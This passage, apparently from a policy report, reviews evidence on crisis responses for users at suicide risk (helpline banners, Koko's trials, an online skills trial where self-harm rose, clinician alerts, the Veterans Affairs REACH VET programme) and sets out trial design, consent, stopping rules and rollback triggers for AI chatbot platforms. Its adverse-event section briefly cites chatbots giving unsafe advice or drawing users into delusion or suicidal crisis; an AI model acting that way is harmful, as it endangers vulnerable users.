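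Messages like Koko's may also lose their effect when people see them repeatedly. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) adapted Koko's method for 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts, who answered six short surveys a day for two weeks. The tool appeared 221 times in total, to 36 of them. They responded to it 87% of the time, which a company that tracked only engagement would have considered a success, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. The researchers had set a low threshold, so the tool often appeared when people reported only slight suicidal intent and may not have thought a helpline call necessary. The study also had no comparison group.

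### What helplines do for the people who call

A banner that directs people to a helpline can help only if the helpline is effective. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of services that adults with suicidal thoughts can use without a referral or a long wait. Sixteen of the studies covered phone or text services. The review found consistent falls in distress and suicidal thoughts, except at a moderated online forum in the Netherlands. Of 106 forum users who answered a survey, 35% felt better after visiting, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse.

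Many of the helpline studies compared how callers felt at the beginning and end of the same conversation. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later without calling. The studies also provide little evidence about the following weeks. Spahn and colleagues describe the demonstrated effects as mainly short-term and ask for randomised trials where feasible.

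Two studies suggest that the conversation itself contributes to callers' improvement. In a study of 1,507 monitored calls to the US helpline, callers improved more when the counsellor had completed a particular course in suicide intervention. In another study, 79% of 550 people who had received follow-up calls from a helpline said that the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. That figure is striking, although people who agree to such an interview may be unusually grateful, and nobody can be sure what they would have done without the calls.

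Of the suicidal and other crisis callers whom the US helpline referred to mental health services, only 44% went on to use them.

### Why more contact need not mean fewer attempts

Helpline contact is a surrogate outcome. A banner prevents a suicide attempt only if the user notices it, contacts the helpline and reaches someone, the conversation helps, and the benefit lasts until the user would otherwise have made the attempt. A company usually measures only the first step or two.

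Suppose a company shows Koko's messages to 1,000 flagged users, and the true effect is the 4.4-point difference found when non-responders are counted as non-users. About 44 more people would contact a service. If 3.1% of flagged users would otherwise harm themselves in the next 18 months, that is 31 of the 1,000, but only one or two of the extra 44. Even if contacting a service once halved a person's risk for the whole 18 months, the messages would prevent fewer than one of the 31 cases.

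If the messages mainly persuaded people in great danger, so that the extra callers had ten times the average risk, the same calculation would give about seven cases prevented. So it matters who makes contact as well as how many do. A redesigned banner that doubled its clicks by attracting mildly distressed or curious users might prevent no attempts, and the extra calls could lengthen the wait for someone in immediate danger.

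Contact with a helpline can also replace other help. Someone who would have told a sister or gone to hospital may text a counsellor instead. That might be better or worse for them, but the company couldn't tell which, because its data would show only that they texted.

A company can reasonably use clicks to find a broken link or choose between two layouts. If it wants to claim that its banner prevents self-harm, it has to measure self-harm, because an intervention that many people use can still leave them worse off.

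### A trial in which self-harm rose

Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, measured self-harm directly. Four US health systems routinely gave patients a depression questionnaire that asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. The researchers used the records to find adults who had reported such thoughts on more than half the days in the previous two weeks, and randomly assigned 18,882 of them to three groups:

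- *Care management.* Staff sent regular messages assessing the patient's suicide risk, encouraged suitable follow-up care and passed recommendations to the patient's clinicians.
- *Skills training.* Patients could use an online programme that taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, acting against an urge, and paced breathing. A coach sent encouragement and reminders.
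- *Usual care.* Patients kept whatever care they already had. The researchers never contacted them.

Both programmes lasted up to a year and ran mostly through the health systems' online messaging. The researchers searched health records and death certificates for self-harm in the 18 months after each patient entered the trial. They counted every patient in their assigned group, including those who ignored the invitation.

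| Group | Patients analysed | Took part | Harmed themselves | Estimated risk over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | 6,230 | 31% | 172 | 3.27% |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 39% | 206 | 3.92% |
| Usual care | 6,187 | not applicable | 162 | 3.10% |

The paper's abstract gives the risk under usual care as 3.27%, the same as for care management, which is almost certainly a misprint. Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives 3.10%, which fits the counts, since fewer patients harmed themselves under usual care than under care management. All three percentages are higher than simple division would give, presumably because they allow for patients who left the health systems before the 18 months ended.

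The researchers compared the groups using the hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For skills training it was 1.29, with a plausible range of 1.02 to 1.64, so patients offered the training harmed themselves about 30% more often. That amounts to roughly eight more people per 1,000 over 18 months. For care management the ratio was 1.07, with a range of 0.84 to 1.37, which gives no sign of benefit but doesn't rule out a modest one. Of the 540 patients who harmed themselves, 45 died, too few to compare deaths between the groups.

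### Explaining the increase

Chance could explain some or all of the increase, because the bottom of the range is barely above 1. When the researchers counted only self-harm that led to death or hospital admission, the ratio was 1.34, but the range (0.94 to 1.91) included 1, which would mean no difference. A broader definition, which added some injuries and poisonings not originally recorded as self-harm, gave 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). All three ratios are above 1, so there is little evidence of benefit here even if the apparent harm is due to chance.

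Patients offered the training might also have been more willing to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate. If so, the difference should have been smaller for the most serious cases, where patients have less choice about seeking care. The difference was not smaller for those cases, though the wide range makes this a weak test.

The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes the researchers' suggestion that some patients find the programmes too limited and "become more discouraged". They note that in both programmes, patients who started and then stopped within three months had the highest risk, while those who actively declined had the lowest (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults*, 2022).

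Discouragement would help to explain why only the skills training did worse than usual care. In their slides on the trial, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, Simon and Shortreed (2021) report that about 1,650 of the patients who started the skills training were no longer taking part after three months, compared with about 315 of those who started care management. If a disappointing start is harmful, it could have harmed many more people in the training group. But random assignment doesn't protect this comparison from bias, because patients chose whether to give up early, and some may have stopped because they were already getting worse.

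Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University wrote in an accompanying editorial that the method of delivery may have failed, rather than the therapy. Full dialectical behaviour therapy includes individual and group sessions and has reduced repeated self-harm among research volunteers. The online version kept four skills and dropped the group sessions. Simon and Shortreed asked in their slides whether they had skipped a step by going from studies of a few hundred motivated volunteers to an unsolicited offer sent to thousands of people.

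That last explanation matters most for AI platforms. Torok, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prevention using self-guided digital interventions*, combined 16 randomised comparisons of self-help apps and websites, with 4,398 participants. People given the programmes had slightly less severe suicidal thoughts immediately afterwards, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Torok and colleagues concluded that such programmes should be promoted widely, but their main result concerned suicidal thoughts and came from people who had joined a study. Simon and colleagues made an unrequested offer to everyone who met a threshold, which is closer to wide promotion, and found more self-harm.

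A chatbot that suggests breathing exercises to a flagged user is making a similar offer. It may do better, because it can detect at once that an exercise isn't helping and change course. Simon thinks the trial was weaker for lacking such real-time feedback, since the team could not tell how a patient was receiving its messages. But SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that all the trial's patients had access to specialist mental health care, while many chatbot users have nobody else to turn to if the exercise doesn't help. The trial did not test helpline banners, so it does not show that they cause self-harm.

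Without a comparison group, the researchers would probably have missed the problem. A company could have published as good news that almost four in ten patients took up the training and that about 96% of those offered it had no recorded self-harm.

Even with a comparison group, the warning was hard to interpret. An ethics board had ruled that safety checks during the trial could not include outcomes for people who had actively refused a programme. These patients turned out to have the lowest risk, so excluding them made the programmes look more dangerous than they were. The last check raised an alarm, but when the programmers added those patients back, the difference between groups fell below the threshold for concern, and the safety board let recruitment continue as planned.

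### Alerts to clinicians

Some hospitals use software to estimate a patient's suicide risk and alert a professional, who decides what to do. Alerting a professional is more intrusive than sending the patient a message, but the professional has training and access to the patient's records.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms of alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a patient arrived, a model used their diagnoses, medications and earlier visits to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the chance was 2% or more, the system chose at random between a pop-up that interrupted the clinician and a small notice in the patient's file.

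Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up, compared with 4% of the 307 visits with the notice. They either did not carry out or did not record some of these assessments. Their notes included an assessment in 22% of the pop-up visits, compared with 8% of similar visits a year earlier.

The form of an alert can largely determine whether anyone acts on it, even when the recipient is a professional at work. OpenAI could test whether friends respond to a Trusted Contact notice more often when it comes by text message than by email.

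The Vanderbilt trial could not show whether the alerts protected patients, because the records contained no suicide attempts in either group within 30 days. The model's estimates implied there would be about 19. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the records missed attempts treated elsewhere. Prevention is unlikely to explain the difference, since hardly anyone in the notice group was assessed.

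A trial in three large US health systems may provide more evidence. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* describes a design in which sites start using a suicide risk model at different, randomly chosen times, so the sites still waiting serve as the comparison.

### The Veterans Affairs programme

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has used automated risk detection nationally since 2017. Each month, its REACH VET programme identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility whose records suggest the highest suicide risk. A coordinator informs each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and tries to contact the patient. By the end of 2018, clinicians were reaching about 61% of the patients identified.

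The department did not randomise patients, so its evaluators had to build a comparison from the records. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, ran the same model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. They also looked at patients just below the cut-off, whom the programme did not include. For each group they compared the six months before the model picked someone out with the six months after:

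| Change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt | During the programme | Before it existed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk 0.1% | down 10 points | down 7 points |
| Patients just below the cut-off | down 4 points | down 3 points |

A company that evaluates a crisis feature by following flagged users over time may credit the feature with improvement that would have happened anyway. The second column shows that recorded attempts fell by 7 percentage points among the highest-risk patients when there was no programme to help them. The model tends to flag people at a bad moment, often soon after an attempt, and many then improve. The fall was 3 points larger during the programme, but 1 of those points also appeared among patients the programme did not cover, so the programme might explain the other 2.

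After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated the effect at 5 points. Surprisingly, this simple adjustment more than doubles the estimate, and the groups' attempt rates were already following slightly different trends before the model identified anyone. The programme probably helped, since patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

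There is no sign so far that the programme reduced deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and found no association between the programme and suicide. Their two-year estimate is compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients. They also suggest that the programme may work less well for some of the people most likely to die, such as men, because people who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt.

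The programme can have little effect on the total number of suicides, because most people who die are never in the top 0.1%. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of the department's patients who died by suicide. Even if the response had saved everyone the model correctly identified, it would have prevented fewer than one in 50 of those deaths.

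### Alerts to relatives and police visits

None of these studies tested an automated alert to a parent or friend, or a wellness check. OpenAI and Meta do not appear to have published a randomised trial of either response, and Facebook usually did not learn what happened after it called the police. The veterans' programme is weak evidence for how well either would work, because its staff could change a patient's treatment, while a parent who receives an alert may have no training and may be contributing to the teenager's distress.

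Expert agreement cannot replace evidence that the response helps. Coppersmith and colleagues describe a panel of 24 specialists who discussed what researchers should do when someone in a study reports being at high risk. About 94% agreed that the research team should contact the person, within 12 to 24 hours if the danger was imminent. This rule is sensible for a research team with trained staff and the participant's consent, but the panel's agreement does not show that the contact prevents attempts, and it does not cover handing the task to a relative or the police.

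The trials of milder responses offer some evidence about how people might react. In the Dutch trial, 11% of participants said they avoided the helpline mainly because they feared other people would find out. Many others did not think their problems were serious enough, and they might find an alert to a relative disproportionate. Spahn and colleagues reviewed a Canadian study of an online suicide prevention service in which many users left when the site asked for personal information.

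Coppersmith and colleagues note that study participants may also hide suicidal thoughts, or stop answering surveys, if they know that researchers will act on a worrying reply. A study of phone calls from researchers found mixed evidence of this. A message to a parent is more daunting than a call from a researcher, so alerts could well have a larger effect. If so, the detector will miss more people, and the company may see only that the number of alerts has fallen.

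Police visits could make the milder responses less effective too. More than four in ten of Koko's reluctant users feared that contacting a helpline would bring the police, and Koko could truthfully tell them that this almost never happens. A chatbot company that refers its own users to the police can't offer the same reassurance about its chatbot. Some users may not distinguish the chatbot from the helpline it recommends, and may avoid both. No one knows whether wellness checks save enough people to justify that risk.

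## Designing a trial and monitoring after launch

A company that wants to know whether its alerts or wellness checks protect people needs a randomised trial. The largest AI platforms have enough users in crisis to run one, but their main obstacle is that they cannot see which users later attempt suicide or die. The company has to choose an outcome, a comparison group, a unit of randomisation, a form of consent and rules for stopping the trial early. After launch, it needs similar rules for withdrawing the alerts or checks.

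### Outcome

Planners should name one main outcome before the trial starts. If a response has no effect and they test ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

| Outcome | Who can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline click | The company, at once | A click may not lead to a conversation |
| Contact with a service | Users, by survey, or the helpline itself | Many users ignore surveys |
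| Severity of suicidal thoughts | Users, by questionnaire weeks later | Most people with such thoughts never attempt suicide |
| Suicide attempt | Hospitals and insurers | Records miss attempts that nobody treated |
| Death by suicide | Death registers | Deaths are so rare that the trial has to be enormous |

The trial's outcome measure should match the company's claim. If the company says its banner connects people with help, it can measure contact with a helpline. It could give each group in the trial its own phone number or text keyword, so the helpline could count contacts by group without identifying anyone.

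Trials of police visits or alerts to parents should use a more demanding outcome and count suicide attempts. Companies justify both interventions by the danger that someone will otherwise die, and both can do serious harm.

For trials of milder responses, suicidal thoughts are a reasonable compromise as the outcome to measure. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial in which nurses and psychologists talk to people aged 18 to 25 through Facebook Messenger. The main outcome is the intensity of suicidal thoughts after three months, on a scale from 2 to 25. The researchers expect an average of 9.8 in the comparison group and hope for a score 2 points lower in the group that receives the intervention. They need only 386 participants because everyone who answers contributes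 a score, whereas very few would attempt suicide. Even so, they enrolled only 375 people between October 2022 and December 2025, while a large chatbot platform has that many users in crisis every few minutes.

### Sample size

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, planners can estimate the size of a trial with the two-proportion formula:

*people per group = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

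Here p₁ is the share of the comparison group that has the outcome, and p₂ is the share expected with the new response. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance (a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none) and 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real).

| Difference to detect | People per group | Basis for the rates |
|---|---|---|
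| Service use rises from 39.8% to 48.9% | about 460 | Rates that Jaroszewski and colleagues found among Koko users who replied |
| Attempts fall from 2.0% to 1.6% in a year | about 17,300 | Assumption |
| Deaths fall from 50 to 40 per 100,000 in a year | about 705,000 | Assumption |

The last two rows are both for a fall of one-fifth. The trial measuring deaths has to be about 40 times as large because deaths are 40 times rarer in this example.

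The numbers in the table count only people whose outcomes the researchers learn. If 41% of users reply to a survey, as in Koko's trial, the company has to enrol about 1,120 people per group to get 460 replies. Koko got about 325 replies per group, which gave it roughly a 65% chance of detecting the difference it reported.

The assumed 2.0% is close to the rate in the US trial of online skills training, where about 3.1% of patients in usual care harmed themselves over 18 months. But those patients had all reported frequent suicidal thoughts. If half of a platform's flags were mistaken and identified people at almost no risk, the rates would be 1.0% and 0.8%, and the trial would need about 35,000 people per group. A weak detector therefore makes the response harder to test. If the response itself were weak, reducing attempts only from 2.0% to 1.8%, the trial would need even more people, about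 73,000 per group.

The assumed death rate may be too low for people at high risk. In the skills training trial, 45 of about 18,600 patients died by self-harm in 18 months, or roughly 160 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, researchers would need about 220,000 people per group to detect a one-fifth fall in deaths.

Large platforms have enough at-risk users for trials of this size. NPR estimated that 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. A trial measuring suicide attempts would need fewer than 3% of that number, and a trial measuring suicide deaths would need slightly more than all of it. By comparison, Spahn and colleagues found only three studies of messages sent to people identified online as at risk, the largest with 1,403 participants.

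### Comparison group

The comparison group should receive the platform's current response, usually a list of helplines, because the company is deciding whether to replace or add to that response. Almost any message might look effective compared with no response, just as it might compared with a waiting list. It would also be hard to defend deliberately withholding a response after detecting that someone may be in danger, and laws such as California's SB 243 forbid this for companion chatbots.

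Koko showed its list of crisis services to both groups. In the French trial, people in the comparison group see a page of services suited to how severe their suicidal thoughts appear to be. Morgiève and colleagues chose this page to keep the effect on the comparison group small while still offering the most reliable help available online.

Comparing an intervention with the existing response has two drawbacks. The difference between the groups will probably be smaller, so the trial needs more people. The trial also won't show whether the helpline list is useless. A company that doubts its list could add a third group that gets a simpler version, as long as that version complies with the law.

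### Unit of randomisation

Planners can assign individual users, assign whole regions, or give the response to everyone in stages and randomise the order.

| Design | For | Against | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Needs the fewest people and gives the clearest comparison | Users in different groups may talk to each other, and the company must follow up individuals | Banners, messages, notices to contacts |
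| Regions | Covers effects on people who were never flagged and allows cooperation with local services | Regions differ, so the trial needs far more people | Wellness checks |
| Staggered rollout in random order | Everyone eventually gets the response, and it fits the way companies release features | Other changes over time can distort the result, and the comparison group shrinks | Features the company has already decided to launch |

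Individual randomisation should be the default. In 2017 Koko assigned users when they opened an account, because its tool for testing features worked that way, so it randomised 39,450 people to study 1,580. It is usually simpler to assign users when the detector first flags them, and to keep them in the same group if they are flagged again.

A trial that randomises only flagged users would miss one possible harm of alerts to parents. Teenagers who know about the alerts may stop writing openly long before they would be flagged, so the trial would include only those still willing to write. To detect this harm, the company would have to randomise teenagers before telling them about the feature and follow up all of them, flagged or not. That trial would have to be much larger because most participants would never be in crisis.

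Regional randomisation can also reveal such effects, since everyone in a region hears the same announcement. It suits wellness checks because their results depend on local police and ambulance crews, whom the company could brief in advance. But the number of regions limits what the trial can detect, however many users each region has. Suppose a company assigned 25 US states to each group to detect the fall in attempts from 2.0% to 1.6%. If the states' attempt rates typically differed from the average by 0.4 percentage points, the trial would need roughly 40,000 people per group instead of 17,300. If they differed by 0.6 points, no number of users would be enough. Planners can reduce the problem by pairing similar states or using each state's earlier rates as a baseline.

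A staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge design, is the easiest trial design to get a company to accept, because many features reach users in stages anyway and randomising the order takes little extra work. The analysis has to account for other changes during the rollout, such as seasonal changes in suicide and new versions of the chatbot. The groups that get the feature later must also wait long enough for researchers to measure the outcome they care about. If every region gets the feature within six weeks, researchers can compare helpline contacts but will learn almost nothing about suicide attempts over a year.

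### Linking users to health and death records

*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016), the protocol for the skills training trial, describes how researchers planned to find out who had harmed themselves. The three health systems routinely linked their membership files to state death records. Researchers searched the systems' records for treated injuries, and insurance claims for care received elsewhere. They admitted only patients enrolled in the systems' insurance plans, because they could have missed outcomes for anyone else. They also relied on earlier checks of full medical notes, which had confirmed that the diagnostic codes usually meant self-harm with suicidal intent.

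A chatbot company may know only a user's email address, and the name on the account may be false. Koko recorded no identities, so nobody can find out what happened to the people it flagged in 2017.

A platform could obtain the information in four steps:

1. Users who agree to take part give their legal name, date of birth and other details that a register needs to find them.
2. The company sends these details to an independent research centre under a random study number. It sends each person's group separately and never sends the conversations.
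3. The centre asks health systems, insurers and death registers for any matching records. It does not tell them that a chatbot flagged the person.
4. Analysts see study numbers, groups and outcomes, but no names. The company sees only the totals for each group.

Some participants will be lost to follow-up because they give false details, move abroad or change insurer. These losses make the trial less precise, but they bias it only if they differ between the groups, so the centre should search for everyone in the same way. In the French trial, researchers plan to check civil registers using participants' identity and place of birth, and will compare deaths from any cause.

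Linkage also takes time. Physician's Weekly reports that the skills training trial enrolled patients from March 2015 to September 2018 and tracked outcomes until March 2020. A platform could enrol people much faster, but it would still have to follow them for a year to measure how many attempts occur in that period.

The need for permission could limit a trial more than the number of users does. If one in ten flagged users agreed to linkage, a company would have to ask roughly 346,000 people for the attempts trial and 14 million for the deaths trial. A large platform could realistically run the attempts trial alone, but the deaths trial would probably need several companies or several years.

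### Consent

Past trials have handled consent in three ways. The French trial asks everyone for explicit consent on a website before assigning them to a group. This method is the most respectful of the three, but it loses people who won't fill in forms while in distress. Research rules also required the team to exclude anyone under 18, which Morgiève and colleagues call a missed opportunity because younger adolescents are among those most affected by suicidal thoughts.

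The skills training trial used a modified Zelen design, in which researchers assign people to groups first and then seek consent only from those they offer something new. Patients offered a programme received an invitation that explained the study and its risks, and they could refuse. Patients in usual care were not told about the study. This design tests the effect of offering a programme to everyone who qualifies, including people who would never volunteer for research. The objection is that people in the comparison group don't know they are in a study, though this is easier to accept when they lose nothing and an ethics board has approved the arrangement.

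Koko relied on its terms of use. In 2017 the Harvard ethics board approved the analysis of Koko's existing anonymous data. Jaroszewski and colleagues asked how much an app should tell users about varying their experience to test it, and whether experiments in health apps should have to offer more benefit relative to their risk than experiments elsewhere.

### The dispute over Koko's later experiment

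Those questions became a public dispute after *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reported a second trial. In August and September 2022, software looked for more than a thousand keywords in what people aged 18 to 25 wrote on platforms including Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram. It directed some people who seemed at risk to Koko's chatbot, which showed them a privacy policy and terms of service that allowed research use of their data. If their answers confirmed the risk, Koko randomly gave them either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise. The exercise asked what was upsetting them, how they might cope and whom they could talk to, then produced a safety plan, along with the hotline details and pictures of cats.

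The trial had 374 participants. Ten minutes later, those who had done the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness. They were also more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources they were given.

The researchers described the project as "nonhuman subjects research", so the usual requirement for informed consent did not apply. Jessica Schleider, a co-author then at Stony Brook University, said that Koko's staff had designed the study and collected the data, while her team only analysed records without names. The university's ethics board had therefore decided that the university was not doing research on people.

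Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the experiment "completely, horribly unethical" because it tried an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that the study did nothing to protect users who felt worse because of the exercise, and asked whether any of them had since died. He also doubted that removing names made the data safe, because participants had given their age, gender identity and sexual identity.

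Rob Morris, Koko's founder and a co-author, replied that a consent form at that moment would have driven many people away and cut them off from help. He said social media companies were doing too little for users at risk and did not follow up with them at all, and that he wanted to give the companies evidence for something better. When a reporter asked whether Koko had monitored longer-term effects, he said it had, but gave no results. He declined to say whether participants had meaningfully consented.

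Morris has a good argument against a long form in the middle of a crisis, and his comparison group received the response most platforms already gave. But his argument does not justify going without independent review. An ethics board that examined the whole experiment could have allowed a short explanation instead, and still required a longer follow-up, a plan for people who got worse, and a message afterwards telling participants about the study. The university reviewed only its own part, and Koko did not have to seek any other review.

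A company can avoid much of the consent problem by asking adults, when they set up a feature like OpenAI's Trusted Contact, whether it may vary its crisis response at random and link their records. The people who agree will not be typical, so a trial of a mild message may still need a Zelen design. For alerts and police visits, where a mistake can't be undone, explicit consent in advance is better, even though the results may not apply to people who refuse.

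### Stopping rules

A safety board independent of the company should see the results for each group while the trial is running and be able to stop it. The board needs written stopping rules before the trial starts, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If it checks five times and uses the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%.

The board can require very strong evidence to stop a trial early for benefit and weaker evidence to stop it for harm. Suppose half the participants in the attempts trial had completed their follow-up, and 173 people in the comparison group had attempted suicide. The difference would not pass the usual threshold for statistical significance until about 211 people in the group assigned the new response had attempted suicide. A board might reasonably pause the trial at 200. It should count everyone assigned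 to each group, which the safety checks in the skills training trial did not do.

Unlike a hospital, ChatGPT has enough users in crisis to fill a trial of 34,600 people within hours, long before the first suicide attempt is recorded. A stopping rule can't protect anyone if all the participants have already received the response, so OpenAI should enrol people in stages, perhaps 1,000 and then 5,000, and wait for early follow-up before each increase.

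### Adverse events to count

An adverse event is any harm that occurs after an intervention, whether or not the intervention caused it. Before launch, a company needs a list of adverse events to monitor, since staff are unlikely to record harms that nobody has told them to look for.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point. It lists 22 types of harm, drawn from 32 theoretical and opinion articles, in five groups: direct psychiatric harm, harm to relationships and behaviour, harm to thinking and learning, unsafe output, and problems of privacy and regulation. Thirteen articles mentioned data security, and only one mentioned damage to a patient's relationship with a therapist. These counts reflect researchers' concerns, not how often the harms occur, and Diel and colleagues stress that the rates and effects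 of most of these harms are unknown.

The catalogue covers chatbots in general, so a company has to select the relevant items and add the harms of escalation:

| Event | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The user becomes more distressed or suicidal after the response | Follow-up questions and linked records |
| The chatbot gives a wrong number or unsuitable advice | Test conversations and user reports |
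| The system misses a crisis | Samples of unflagged conversations, and reports from families and clinicians |
| Sensitive information reaches the wrong person | Security logs and complaints |
| A parent or contact reacts with punishment or violence | Confidential follow-up with the user |
| A wellness check leads to injury, arrest or forced admission to hospital | Agreements with emergency services, and follow-up with the user |
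| Users hide their distress or leave | Comparison of randomly assigned groups |
| The user becomes dependent on the chatbot, sleeps less or withdraws from other people | Patterns of use over weeks, and surveys |

The last row is easy to overlook because each message may be safe on its own. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and recommends tracking how a person changes instead of grading isolated replies. This is sensible, but it involves closer surveillance, so a company could begin with users who consent.

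News stories and lawsuits can add types of event to the list. They cannot show how often these events happen, because journalists hear about the worst cases and nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviews such reports.

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of wellness checks when calculating an injury rate. With a denominator, even a count of zero can be informative. If Meta had followed up its 19,000 referrals from 2025 and found no serious injuries, it could have said with reasonable confidence that the true rate was below about one in 6,000.

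After launch, the company can continue the trial by keeping a small, randomly chosen holdout group of flagged users on the previous response. It can then compare the two groups to learn whether the new response causes events such as self-harm. If self-harm rises in both groups, the cause is probably something other than the new response.

### Rechecking after a model update

AI companies often replace their models, and a new version can change what the detector flags, what the chatbot says and what users tell it. Trial evidence therefore becomes less reliable with each update. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit, said that evaluating a constantly changing system was nearly impossible. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought that developers should test continuously while the FDA audits their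 methods, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

Jacobson's approach is workable if the company follows a fixed routine:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same set of labelled conversations, which the developers have never seen.
2. Run the new detector silently beside the old one on real conversations. Clinicians then read the cases where the two disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.
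3. Use test accounts to check that banners appear and alerts arrive.
4. Release the update to a small random share of users, compare the adverse events, and then expand.

The test set has to be large enough to detect a decline that matters. By the formula used earlier, about 80 true cases per version are enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, but detecting a fall to 75% takes about 1,100. Running both versions on the same conversations usually reduces these numbers. The set should also include long conversations and accounts with a history, because Diel and colleagues note that replies get worse as a chat goes on, while most tests start with an empty chat.

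A company can update its model during a trial without invalidating the results if it releases the new model to both groups at the same time, records the date and checks whether the difference between the groups changed. If the update changes the crisis response itself, for example by adding coping exercises to a message that only gave a helpline number, the company needs a new trial because it is testing a different intervention. For a regulated device, an FDA change control plan could specify which updates require a new trial.

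### When to roll back

A rollback restores the previous version of a detector or response. Staff who have just launched a feature will be reluctant to withdraw it, so the company should set the triggers beforehand. The thresholds here are examples, not established standards:

| Trigger | Example threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery fails | Any test alert does not arrive | Repair it the same day and tell enrolled users |
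| The detector misses more cases | Sensitivity falls by 5 points, overall or in any major language | Restore the old detector |
| Mistaken flags increase | Positive predictive value falls by a third | Suspend alerts and keep the banner |
| Someone suffers serious harm | One death or serious injury during a wellness check | Pause the checks while the safety board reviews the case |
| The groups diverge | Self-harm exceeds the rate in the holdout group by a margin set in advance | Restore the old response |

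The number of flags is a poor trigger on its own. If it halves after an update, the detector may be broken, users may have become more guarded, or fewer people may be in crisis. Rerunning the detector on the labelled conversations would show whether it had changed.

Pausing wellness checks after one death is the hardest of these rules to defend, because people may die as a result of the pause. The case for it is that nobody knows how many lives the checks save, and that a short review may find a fault that would cause more deaths. During the pause, the chatbot should still direct people in immediate danger to the emergency services.

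The company should withdraw only the faulty part, because abruptly removing a chatbot from people who depend on it could cause the kind of crisis the company is trying to prevent. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of a companion app that had shut down. The users compared the loss to the death of a loved one.

### Who else sees the data

A company that finds harm in its own data has reasons to explain it away, so someone outside the company should see the same data. The safety board should continue after launch, receive a report of every serious adverse event within days, and be free to publish its advice if the company ignores it.

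Speakers at the FDA meeting proposed further outside checks. Two MIT researchers wanted companies to provide a technical connection that would let independent researchers, clinicians and patients run simulated crises on a current model. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies to take part in monitoring, and the consultancy Healthsperien proposed a national registry of long-term outcomes. An open testing connection is the quickest of these to set up and exposes no private conversations, but it can test only the system's behavior, not what happens to people, which a registry could track.

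Researchers and platforms have worked together on a smaller scale. *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)* (2023) is the public registration of a randomised trial on RallyPoint, a social network for US service members and veterans. The investigators developed an algorithm to identify posts showing distress, and planned to test a way of getting more of the writer's peers to reply. Registration makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished, because anyone can see that the trial was planned and ask what it found.

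The public does not need individual records, so a company could publish quarterly figures instead: the number of flags, the share that reviewers rejected, the number of alerts and wellness checks, the share of these it followed up, and the serious adverse events among them. Very small counts for a town or age group could identify someone, so the company should combine them with counts from other groups before publishing.

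## Arguments for and against requiring trials before launch

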